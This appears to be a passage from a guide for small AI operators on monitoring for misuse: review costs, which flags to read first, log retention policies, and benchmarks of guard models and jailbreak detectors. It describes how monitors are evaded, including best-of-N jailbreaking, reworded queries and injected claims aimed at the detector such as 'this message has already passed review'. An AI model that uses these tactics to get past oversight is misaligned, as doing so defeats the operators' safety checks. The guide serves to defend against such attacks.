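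An operator can use the same prices to decide whether the second detector is worth having. Reviewing all 509 flags would cost about $1,270 a day, and reviewing 58 would cost $145. The second detector therefore saves about $1,125 a day but lets through 0.9 more cases of misuse a day. It pays for itself if an average miss costs less than about $1,250. For anything worse, such as an attack on a hospital, hiring more reviewers is the better choice on these figures, if the operator can afford them.

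Many small operators cannot, and then $2.50 understates the cost of a false alarm. Once the reviewer's day is full, each false flag also displaces another flag, which might have been real. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) therefore argues that the decision to send an item to a person should depend on the length of the queue. Its rule compares the expected loss from trusting the automated judgement on that item with the delay that reviewing it would add for the rest of the queue. In practice, the threshold for review is higher on busy days than on quiet ones.

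An operator can set a limit on false alarms instead of putting a dollar figure on every miss, which for some misses would mean almost nothing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an earlier version of Anthropic's system whose thresholds were set this way. Anthropic tested many combinations of thresholds for the prompt and response detectors and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits. One limit allowed the false positive rate to rise by at most half a percentage point on a public collection of multi-turn conversations. Anthropic was limiting how often it refused innocent users, whereas a team with one reviewer would base its limit on how many flags that person can review. In the example, that limit is 0.13%, or less than 0.09% once weekends count.

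An operator can also wait before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every alarm is expensive when intruders are rare, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes setting a waiting time as a compromise. Similarly, when OpenAI's monitoring finds that an account has reached a set level of risk, the account may go to a deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a person. Waiting is suitable when misuse takes many messages to do harm, but not when a single request could produce an abusive image.

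### Choosing which flags to read first

Reading flags in order of arrival is fair and simple, and it works well enough when the reviewer clears the queue every day and no flag is urgent. When there are more flags than the reviewer can read, some will be read too late or not at all, and ranking the flags lets the operator choose which ones instead of leaving it to chance.

A sensible ranking depends on how likely each flag is to be real, how much harm it would mean, and how long it takes to check. If a flag has a 5% chance of being a $10,000 fraud and takes ten minutes to check, reviewing it prevents an expected $50 of harm per minute. If another has an 80% chance of being $20 worth of spam and takes one minute, reviewing it prevents an expected $16 per minute. The fraud flag should come first even though it is probably a false alarm. Makhijani and colleagues define the value of a review in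 much the same way, but they also count how many people are likely to see a post, which has no equivalent in a private chat. User reports may deserve a high rank, since more than half of those Civitai received in 2024 led to action.

With strict ranking, the lowest flags may never reach the top. Makhijani and colleagues tested one formula that adds a bonus that grows the longer a job has waited. In their simulation, a larger bonus meant fewer jobs missed their deadline, but the urgent ones waited longer. They also compared strict ranking of whole categories with a system that reserved 40% of reviewers' choices for a lower-priority category. Strict ranking did better when reviewers were scarce, as they are on a team with one reviewer, and the reserved share did better when there were more of them. A one-reviewer team should still keep a few of its 72 daily reviews for low-ranked flags, because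 otherwise it will never learn whether they are ranked too low.

### What reading everything would cost

If the operator in the example had people read every conversation instead of using detectors, 50,000 conversations at five minutes each would take 4,167 hours a day, the work of almost 700 reviewers. At a hurried 15 seconds each, the operator would still need 35 reviewers.

Published estimates for much larger services suggest that full manual review is expensive but not absurd. One assumes that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber pays $20 a month and sends ten queries a day, and that a person can check each query in 15 seconds. At wages of $5 to $15 an hour, checking would cost $6.25 to $18.75 per subscriber per month, or about 31% to 94% of the subscription price. Another estimates that checking Google's roughly three trillion searches a year at one cent each would cost $30 billion, about two thirds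 of the estimated profit from search. Both assume that a glance at a single query is enough, so they are probably too low for misuse that shows only over a whole conversation.

Reading a random sample of conversations reduces review time, but it reduces the number of cases found in the same proportion. If the operator in the example read a random 1% of its conversations, it would spend 42 hours a day, the same as on the first detector's flags, but would find one case of misuse every ten days instead of nine a day. Sampling is much more useful for estimating what the detectors miss than for catching people.

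Automated filtering does far better as long as the filter works against people trying to evade it. Supporters of filtering argue that it needn't work very well, because some of the worst misuse takes many requests. Suppose that building a weapon takes 100 queries, that reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of all traffic, and that each of the 100 queries has only a 5% chance of being in that group. The chance that at least one of them reaches a reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A weak detector is therefore good enough if the operator bans the user at that point.

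This argument assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. A user who finds a wording that the detector doesn't recognise can use it 100 times, and the true chance of catching that user may then be close to 5%. Opening new accounts also helps a user avoid the consequences of being caught. Even if the 99.4% is right, about one attacker in 200 would get through, which may be too many when a single success could be catastrophic. Misuse that takes only one request has just a 5% chance of being detected. A small operator can rely on a weak filter to catch misuse that takes many requests if it also watches for linked accounts, but it needs high recall wherever one response is enough to do the harm.

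## Deciding what to record and who may read it

A reviewer can judge a flag in five minutes only if the operator has recorded what the reviewer needs to see. Information that wasn't recorded is usually gone by the time of the review, but keeping records creates the risk of a leak. The operator therefore has to decide before launch what to record, how long to keep it, and who may read it.

### What each record allows

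In the earlier case, a user asked a writing assistant for a text telling a stranger to pay a fee before collecting a prize. The prompt shows what the user wanted, and the response shows whether the assistant supplied it. The account shows whether the same user has asked for forty such texts addressed to forty names, and the operator can suspend it. Request times help to tell a script from a person, since a novelist is unlikely to make forty requests in two minutes. The log should also separate the user's text from the model's, to avoid AI Dungeon's mistake.

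The operator of an agent needs to record the whole *trace*, meaning the messages, tool calls and tool results in order. If an agent sends an email to 400 addresses, its last response may be only "Done," and the evidence is in the tool calls. Traces are riskier to store than chats. A single call to an email tool may return somebody's entire inbox, including messages from people who have never used the product. Other results contain passwords, which software can strip out before the trace reaches the log.

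Detector scores are worth keeping for every conversation, flagged or not, along with the version of the detector that produced them. The operator can then work out, without rerunning the detector, how many conversations a different threshold would have flagged last month.

Anthropic advises operators to store an ID with each API call so that they can quickly find a specific conversation later, for example if the provider complains about a request. It also suggests that customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service turn on a private storage area for prompts and responses. The guidance doesn't cover tool calls or detector scores, so an operator that recorded only the items it lists would have little evidence when investigating an agent.

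### Tying requests to users

An account is useful for monitoring only if it takes some effort to replace. When a product works without sign-up, the operator can recognise a user only by a browser cookie or a network address, and the user can change either in a minute. Getting a new email address takes slightly longer, and a new phone number or payment card usually costs money. But each extra requirement drives away some innocent users and gives the operator more personal data to protect. A reasonable compromise is to ask for an email address at sign-up, and for a card only before unlocking features that can do more harm, such as sending messages in bulk.

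Operators that pass user IDs on to the provider should hash them first. A plain hash gives weak protection because the same email address always produces the same string, so anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this. The operator keeps the key and a table linking each hash to an account, so it can find the user when the provider reports abuse under a hash. The hash has to stay the same across sessions, or the provider can't tell that they belong to the same user. Hashing the ID doesn't change the prompts, which may contain the user's name.

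Sending all traffic under one key without user IDs puts every user's access at risk and also makes the provider's search for patterns less reliable. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Together, the questions might reveal an attack. But if both arrive under a key that thousands of people share, the provider can't tell one attacker from two students on the same security course, so it may miss a real attack or mistake harmless questions for one.

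Giving each business customer its own key helps with this and limits the damage from theft, because the operator can cancel a stolen key without interrupting other customers.

### The dispute over retention in 2026

Providers also keep records. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and responses within 30 days, unless it needs them for longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law. Some business customers have instead agreed on *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing the request. The provider can still screen each request as it comes in, but can't compare it with earlier ones.

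Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires 30 days' retention on every platform that offers these models. By default, no employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but that it was essential for catching attacks spread over many requests.

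OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which searches for patterns across related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The conversations stay on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act, while the customer receives the full alert. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

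On 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes storage in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They send flags to the customer's staff. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, adds that the 30-day requirement remains, and that Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related conversations.

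| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where conversations are stored | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google for customers who buy through them | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The provider, though eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
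| What the automated system sees | Prompts and responses from the past 30 days | Related conversations, over a period OpenAI did not give in its preview | A rolling window of stored conversations, in occasional 15-minute scans |
| Who reviews flags | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, while OpenAI decides on enforcement from the category and severity | The customer's staff |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Rollout began in September | Public beta since 23 November |

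Both newer systems are therefore in use, though only eligible customers can get them. The September date for OpenAI's rollout comes from a Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for the same month, and a prospective customer should ask for it, since the preview gave almost no detail. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the beta of Anthropic's system works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft to follow. When customers buy through Amazon's Bedrock or Google, the cloud company runs the safeguards.

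According to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), the beta covers requests sent through the main Messages interface on Anthropic's own platform. Its "zero retention" doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs, or sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts.

OpenAI has since started testing a further step, a pilot announced on 25 November that keeps prompts encrypted even while the model processes them inside isolated hardware (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). The protection depends on attestation, a technical check that the hardware is secure and running the intended software.

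Most small operators are still under the older rules. Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers temporary zero retention on the Fable models, but only for their own internal business applications. The exception is when the maker of a product has agreed other terms. An operator that builds a public chatbot on Fable 5.2 should therefore expect Anthropic to hold its users' conversations for at least 30 days, and tell users so. An operator that can't accept this and already qualifies for zero retention can use an earlier Claude model.

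### Whether keeping conversations is worth the risk

The argument for keeping records is that some misuse can't be seen in any single exchange. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A system that discards each exchange can refuse hundreds of them without detecting that they came from the same person. A stolen key is similarly hard to spot, because each request may look ordinary and only the change from the owner's usual behaviour reveals the theft. Help Net Security also cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent handed attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

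OpenAI accepts this argument, but it disagreed with Anthropic over who should hold the conversations. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold only the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic has largely moved to OpenAI's position.

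Storing only scores and summaries would reveal less in a leak, but a score records only what the detector could recognise at the time. If an operator learns of a new kind of fraud in November, it can run a new detector over October's conversations only if it kept them.

The case against retention is strongest for regulated businesses. Banks, hospitals and law firms hold material that a provider's reviewers are not permitted to see. Anthropic's customers also told it that they had to notify their own clients and update contracts for each additional company holding their data. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that storage by the provider is hard to approve under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and under the rules for health and financial records. Anthropic's deletion schedule and access log reduce the risk of abuse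 by its staff, but they don't give a reviewer the legal right to read a patient's file. Moving the data to the customer answers that objection.

It doesn't remove the danger of a breach, however. At 50,000 conversations a day, an operator that keeps 30 days of text has 1.5 million conversations that a breach could expose. Storing them itself, rather than with the provider, is safer only if its security is at least as good as the provider's, and many small companies' security probably isn't. The flaw that exposed every AI Dungeon story, for example, was in Latitude's own game.

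Nobody has shown that 30 days is the right period. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argues for keeping data for a meaningful time without claiming that detection requires 30 days. Anthropic also didn't disclose the length of the scanning window when it announced the system, so customers couldn't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to escape notice. A user who makes one suspicious request a week leaves four or five in a 30-day log but only one in a seven-day log. In the stolen-key case, the misuse lasted about three weeks, so a seven-day log would have lost most of the evidence by the time it ended. Thirty days seems a sensible default, though slow frauds such as romance scams can outlast it.

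### Who has to review the flags

If the provider's staff don't read the conversations, someone else has to. Help Net Security noted that a regulated firm using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards now has to staff an alert queue. A large bank already has people with the clearance and training to do this, but a company of twenty probably doesn't.

The system describes each suspected problem in a *Safety Case*, which the customer can feed into its existing security software. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, writes that a case lists the category of harm, its status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, and that the customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. The case contains no prompts or responses. Exame adds that the customer's staff can't directly read the encrypted records the system stores in their account. Before relying on the system,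 an operator should therefore make sure reviewers can use a transcript ID to find the readable text. The operator can do this most safely by keeping its own log under the same IDs.

These cases may also take much longer than five minutes. In the earlier example, one reviewer with six hours a day spends almost five of them on 58 ordinary flags, leaving about 70 minutes. A case that spans 20 conversations would take 100 minutes at five minutes per conversation, so the reviewer would not have time for one a day. Anthropic's system also targets serious misuse, so the operator still needs its own detectors for spam, harassment and ordinary fraud. An operator with few reviewers and no regulated data may be better off under the standard 30-day rule, because Anthropic's staff then review the flags from Anthropic's monitoring.

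OpenAI's design creates less routine work but could cause more urgent work. OpenAI can act against a customer on the basis of an alert whose underlying text its staff can't read, and the customer then has to show that the activity was legitimate. An operator without its own logs would have nothing to support an appeal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI gave few details about handling false positives. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of designs of this kind in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

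Letting customers review their own flags also assumes they are honest. An alert to the API customer in the Indonesian romance scam would only have warned it to be more careful. Limiting these systems to eligible customers and giving the provider its own copy of the alert both reduce the problem. But a provider that can't read the conversations will find it harder to tell a customer who is investigating abuse from one who is committing it.

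### A minimum set of records for a small operator

The periods below are starting points, and local law may require shorter or longer ones.

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account and sign-up details | The life of the account, plus a year after a ban | The operator can act against one user and recognise one who returns |
| Time, request ID, conversation ID and hashed user ID | One year | These reveal slow patterns and match late complaints to an account, while exposing much less than text if they leak |
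| Prompts and responses, marked by who wrote them | 30 days | Reviewers can judge a flag in context, and new detectors can search recent traffic |
| Tool calls and results, with passwords removed | 30 days | They may be the only evidence of what an agent did |
| Detector scores and versions | One year | The operator can test new thresholds and compare detectors |
| Flagged conversations and the reviewer's decision | Until any appeal is over | The operator can justify a ban or reverse a mistaken one |
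| A log of who opened which conversation | One year | The operator can detect snooping by its own staff |

Flagged conversations need to be kept longer than the normal 30 days because a reviewer may not reach them in time. If the detector flags a conversation on its 27th day in the log and the reviewer has a three-day backlog, automatic deletion could remove the evidence on the day the reviewer opens the case. Copying the conversation to a separate store when the detector flags it prevents this. If the reviewer rejects the flag, the copy can be deleted when the original 30 days end.

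Storage cost is rarely a reason to record less. If conversations average 20 kilobytes, 1.5 million of them take up 30 gigabytes, which costs about a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Agents' traces can be many times larger, mostly because they include tool results such as web pages. An operator that needs to save money can keep every tool call but shorten the longest results.

A small team can copy most of Anthropic's access rules. Nobody reads conversations by default. After a flag or a user's complaint, a reviewer may open only the conversation it concerns, and must give a written reason to read the rest of the account. These rules are weaker with only one reviewer, who may control both the conversations and the access log. The operator can send the log to a second person, such as a founder, who checks a few entries each month and doesn't need to read the conversations.

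The operator can test the logs before launch. One colleague spends an afternoon misusing the product from two accounts, including through an agent if the product has one. The reviewer then tries to reconstruct from the logs who did what and when. Any question the reviewer can't answer points to a missing record, which is much easier to add before real users arrive.

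## Choosing automated detectors

The operator can run automated detectors over logged conversations. The detectors that need the least compute take microseconds per message but recognise only what somebody has already listed. Those that need the most apply a written policy and can recognise a fraud that nobody has listed, but one check may take a second or more. This section covers detectors roughly in order of the compute they need, starting with the least.

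### Word rules and lists of known images

A word rule flags any message that contains a listed term or fits a pattern, such as "fee" within ten words of "prize". It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a message. Rules work best on strings with no innocent use, such as the account number from a confirmed scam, the address of a phishing site, or a jailbreak that people copy word for word. They fail on words whose meaning depends on context, as AI Dungeon's players found, and they miss altered spellings, such as "p4ssw0rd" for "password". The main upkeep is pruning, which was very laborious for Civitai because it had 18,000 concepts. A small team can give every rule an expiry date and renew only those that have produced a correct flag.

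Image matching compares a hash, or fingerprint, of each image with the hashes of known abuse images. An ordinary file hash changes completely if one pixel changes, so operators use perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when somebody resizes or recompresses the picture. Child-protection bodies such as the IWF supply the hash lists, so the operator's staff never have to hold the originals. The operator has to keep the list up to date, and the method can find only images that someone has already reported. It is therefore useful for checking images that users upload, such as a photograph they want altered, but not new images that a model generates. ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety software, launched an independent study in November 2026 of how accurately tools detect child abuse imagery, which should provide better figures.

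### Classifiers trained on examples

A small trained classifier learns from thousands of messages that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is not given the policy behind the labels and has to infer it from the examples. It is fast and cheap, and can be very accurate with enough examples. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform its own model for applying written policies. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites a similar result on 150,000 Reddit comments, where small language models trained for moderation outperformed large ones without that training, with average gains of 11.5% in accuracy and 25.7% in recall.

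Most small operators don't have enough labelled examples to train a classifier. The operator in the earlier illustration confirms about nine cases of misuse a day, so collecting 5,000 would take a year and a half. If its policy changed, it would have to relabel them and train the classifier again. Trained classifiers may also miss new kinds of misuse. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 153,581 examples to detect misbehaviour by AI systems. The model got better at detecting misbehaviour similar to the examples, but not reliably at detecting other kinds. The study didn't cover misuse by users, but a fraud detector could easily have the same weakness.

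A probe, the kind of detector that Anthropic runs on all of one model's traffic, is also a trained classifier. To build one, an engineer runs labelled conversations through the model, saves its activations (the numbers it computes internally), and fits a simple formula that uses them to separate misuse from innocent use. The probe may catch a disguised request if the model has worked out what the request means. But the probe gives a score without a reason, and the engineer has to retrain it for each new version of the model.

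### Guard models and general models

A *guard model* is a language model trained to label text as allowed or forbidden. Many older ones, such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, come with a fixed list of harms. They are quick to install, but they often miss harms that aren't on the list. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four older guard models on public benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average of six general models, though most of the general models were small and old.

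Keeping false alarms low enough for a small team to review reduces recall further. *ExpGuard* (2026) measured recall on specialist topics with the false-positive rate held at 1%. Two versions of the guard model Aegis-Guard caught 43.5% and 46.0% of harmful prompts. The illustrative detector caught 90% at the same false-positive rate, so an operator using one of these guards would find about half as much misuse for the same amount of review.

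Newer guard models take the operator's own policy as input, along with the text to be judged. A general language model can do the same job if the operator puts the policy in its prompt. In both cases, staff can change a rule by editing the policy text. But a vague policy produces inconsistent labels. The text under review may also contain instructions or false claims aimed at the detector, such as "this message has already passed review." The operator has to repeat its tests whenever the policy or the model changes.

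### Specialised products against general models in 2025

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compares products sold as safeguards with ordinary language models. Its benchmark, BELLS, covers 11 categories of harm and has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into benign, borderline and harmful. It also has more than 5,000 versions of these prompts disguised with jailbreaks. Some are in codes such as Base64, some are wrapped in fictional scenarios, and some come from an attacking model that kept rewriting the prompt. The ordinary models were simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign. The tests ran in January and February 2025.

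| System | Type | Direct harmful prompts caught | Jailbreaks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |
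| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |

(The paper's summary table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns swapped. The order here matches its results by category.)

LLM Guard caught four fifths of the jailbreaks but almost none of the same kinds of request made openly. It was apparently detecting the style of a jailbreak rather than the harm in the request. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the blog post that accompanied the paper, adds that some products flagged any question in a jailbreak template, even one asking for a hot chocolate recipe. An operator that bought a jailbreak detector as its only safeguard would have had almost no protection against harmful requests made openly, which such detectors were never meant to catch. NeMo, the best of the five specialised products in the study, was a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt.

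Mariaccia and colleagues also had models respond to the prompts and compared the responses with the same models' classifications. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses contradicted its classifications on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's did on more than half, often because the model answered a question it had classified as harmful. Some of these prompts were borderline, so not every answer was dangerous. But an operator can't assume that a model will refuse every request it can classify as harmful. Asking the same model to classify a request in a separate call can catch harmful requests that it would otherwise answer.

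The blog post also describes a vote among three general models, which raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%. The test had only 100 prompts, so the improvement came from at most four prompts. Running three models also costs more than running one.

### What tests from 2026 show

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the successor to BELLS, partly reverses the earlier study's conclusion. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured delay and cost as well as accuracy. On openly harmful prompts, the guard model Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% with no false alarms and took 0.19 seconds. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and took 0.72 seconds. The difference in detection was not significant. A small team can therefore use a good guard model for ordinary content rules without giving up accuracy.

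The test produced no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, all chosen to be unambiguous. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 500 false flags a day for the illustrative operator. The operator's users also write crime novels and fraud-awareness courses, which are much harder to judge than the test's harmless prompts.

General models still do better than specialised detectors on jailbreaks. Specialised detectors flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, compared with 14.2% for general models. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the attacks but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests. Specialised detectors did better on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. One of them, PIGuard, caught 92.1% of injections with 0.3% false alarms, while no general model caught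 more than 69.2%. The comparison favours PIGuard somewhat, because the general models were asked about harm, with no mention of injection. Almost nothing reliably caught requests drawn as pictures made of keyboard characters.

A newer model, or one that reasons at greater length, isn't necessarily a better detector. Waibl and colleagues found that newer or larger models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), prompts that made models reason longer used more computing but didn't improve detection. The newest general models in BELLS-O are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so current models may do better.

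Benchmarks can also rank detectors in the wrong order for an operator whose traffic is nearly all harmless. About half the items in Hu's tests were harmful, and a model called OLMo looked poor on them because it missed 54% of the harmful ones. When Hu recalculated the models' total weighted errors, assuming that at most 5% of items were harmful and that a miss was no worse than a false alarm, OLMo came first because it raised so few false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the ranking shifts back towards models that miss fewer harmful items.

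### Free tools for a small team

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Anyone can download it and run it with their own policy, and it explains each decision. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracies of 46.3% for the larger version and 43.6% for the smaller. These look low because a case counted as correct only if the model got it right under several policies at once. GPT-5-thinking, a much larger model, scored 43.2%. On an older public moderation test, both versions had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 82.9%.

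In a chat test from the same evaluations, the smaller version of the model resisted only 51% of the time when a user's message was designed to make it write "access granted" against its instructions. This suggests that a fraudster might influence the label by writing instructions into the text, although OpenAI wasn't testing classification. An operator should include a few such attempts in its own tests.

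Several other guard models that take a custom policy have followed:

| Model | Parameters | What it returns | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE-B-A4B (Zentropi) | 25 billion, about 4 billion active at a time | Yes or no | One policy at a time, mainly US English |
| Shieldstral (Mistral) | 3 billion | Probability of "yes" to one question about text or an image | Does less well with short policies |
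| PolicyLM (Musubi Labs) | 1.7 billion | A score for each of several categories | May not respond to a change in a single clause |

*CoPE-B-A4B*, Zentropi's documentation for its model, reports an average precision of 74% and recall of 90% across seven kinds of content. GPT-5.4 had 68% and 95%, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 70% and 82%, and Llama Guard 4, which uses a fixed list of harms, had 50% and 66%. Zentropi wrote the test itself, and nobody should expect 74% precision on live traffic. If a fifth of the test cases broke the policy, the Zentropi model's figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 8%, roughly 60 times the rate the illustrative reviewer can handle. Ordinary conversations are easier to classify than test cases, so the real rate should be far lower, but the operator has to measure it.

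Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained the earlier CoPE model to follow policies instead of memorising them. They gave it the same text several times, under different policies that called for contradictory labels. An operator can test a detector in a similar way, by writing one policy that forbids gambling advertisements and another that allows them, then checking whether the labels change. This matters because, as Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*, a model can score well because its built-in judgement happens to match the operator's rules, then fail when a rule departs from that judgement. Musubi Labs' *PolicyLM* warns that its model applies a policy as a whole and doesn't reliably follow small edits.

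*AdaGuard* (2026) shows how much a detector's measured accuracy can depend on the test. Its 4-billion-parameter guard model classified 89.3% of cases correctly on one benchmark of custom policies and 71.8% on another.

Shieldstral runs on one consumer graphics card. CoPE-B needs a data-centre card with 80 gigabytes of memory, though Zentropi also offers it as a hosted service with a free tier. ROOST provides free software to use with such models. Coop is a console where staff review flags, and Osprey is a rules engine that can act on a detector's output. Osprey handles more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as Bluesky, so a small operator is unlikely to outgrow it. ROOST also hosts "policy packs", ready-made policies that a team can adapt, including OpenAI's set on risks to teenagers. A team can compare detectors on equal terms with CeSIA's *BELLS-O (BELLS Operational)*,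 a free framework that connects about 30 of them through one interface.

### Blocking before the answer or flagging afterwards

The same detector can block a response before the user sees it or flag the conversation later for a person to review.

| | Blocking | Flagging afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for the user | From about 0.1 seconds to more than a second, unless the check runs while the model is writing | None |
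| Computing cost | Higher, because each check has to run at once | Lower, because checks can run together in batches |
| A false alarm | Refuses an innocent user, often without staff knowing | Takes about five minutes of a reviewer's time |
| A correct detection | Prevents the harm | Comes after the response, but may stop the next one |

Checking prompts in batches costs much less than checking them one at a time. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per thousand prompts one at a time and 0.4 cents in batches. For 50,000 prompts a day, that is $6.45 against 20 cents. Reviewing 509 flags would cost far more than either, at $1,270 a day, so a small operator should usually choose the detector with fewer false alarms even if it costs several times as much to run. Computing can still become a large expense at the biggest companies. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as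 16% of total computing in some recent launches.

An operator can reduce the delay by checking the prompt while the model starts its answer, and holding back the answer until the check finishes. To catch harm that appears only in the answer, a detector has to check the text as the model writes it. The BELLS blog post cites Anthropic's results with an early system of this kind, which cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. The system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At 50,000 requests a day, that would be 190 extra refusals a day, most presumably of innocent requests.

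An attacker whose request is blocked also learns that the attempt failed, and can keep rewording it until one version gets through. Flagging doesn't alert the attacker, but it allows the harm to happen before anyone responds. Blocking is therefore better when a single output does the damage, and flagging is better for slower misuse such as romance scams. An operator can combine them by blocking only the highest-scoring cases and flagging less certain ones. The operator should log every block and read a sample each week, since many wrongly refused users leave without complaining.

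### Writing a rule, testing it and revising it

Suppose the operator of the writing assistant wants a guard model to find advance-fee scams, in which the victim pays before receiving a prize, loan or parcel that never comes. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends four parts for a policy, namely instructions, definitions, criteria for what violates it and what is safe, and short examples near the boundary. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) and advises against words such as "usually". The staff start with much less than that:

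| Part | First draft | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Answer 1 for a violation and 0 if safe | Answer 1 for a violation, 0 if safe, and R if a person must decide |
| Definitions | None | An advance fee is any payment the reader must make before receiving a prize, loan, job, parcel or inheritance, whatever the text calls it |
| Violates | Text that asks someone to pay before receiving money or a prize | A message, ready to send, that asks its reader for an advance fee, including a translation of one |
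| Safe | None | Stories about scams, warnings that describe them, and invoices or deposits for named goods and services |
| Needs a person | None | A message, ready to send, that the user says is for training or research |
| Examples | None | Six borderline cases with their labels |

To test the draft, two colleagues separately label 200 cases, made up of 40 scams, 80 ordinary requests, and 80 innocent requests that resemble scams. Where the colleagues disagree, the rule is probably unclear, and they settle its meaning before attributing errors to the model. Real cases are best, but if a language model has to write some of them, it should come from a different family than the detector. In BELLS-O, a small Mistral model scored 97% on tests that another Mistral model had partly written, and 94% after a third model had paraphrased the text.

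In this invented example, the first draft catches 34 of the 40 scams and wrongly flags 26 innocent cases. The six misses are four romance scams that call the fee a "customs charge" and two requests to translate a scam letter. The false flags are 11 invoices and deposits, eight scenes from stories, and seven messages for fraud-awareness courses. Each group of errors leads to a change in the revised version. The course messages are the hardest to deal with because a scammer can also claim to be running a course. The text alone can't show whether the claim is true, so the rule sends these cases to a reviewer, who can look at the account.

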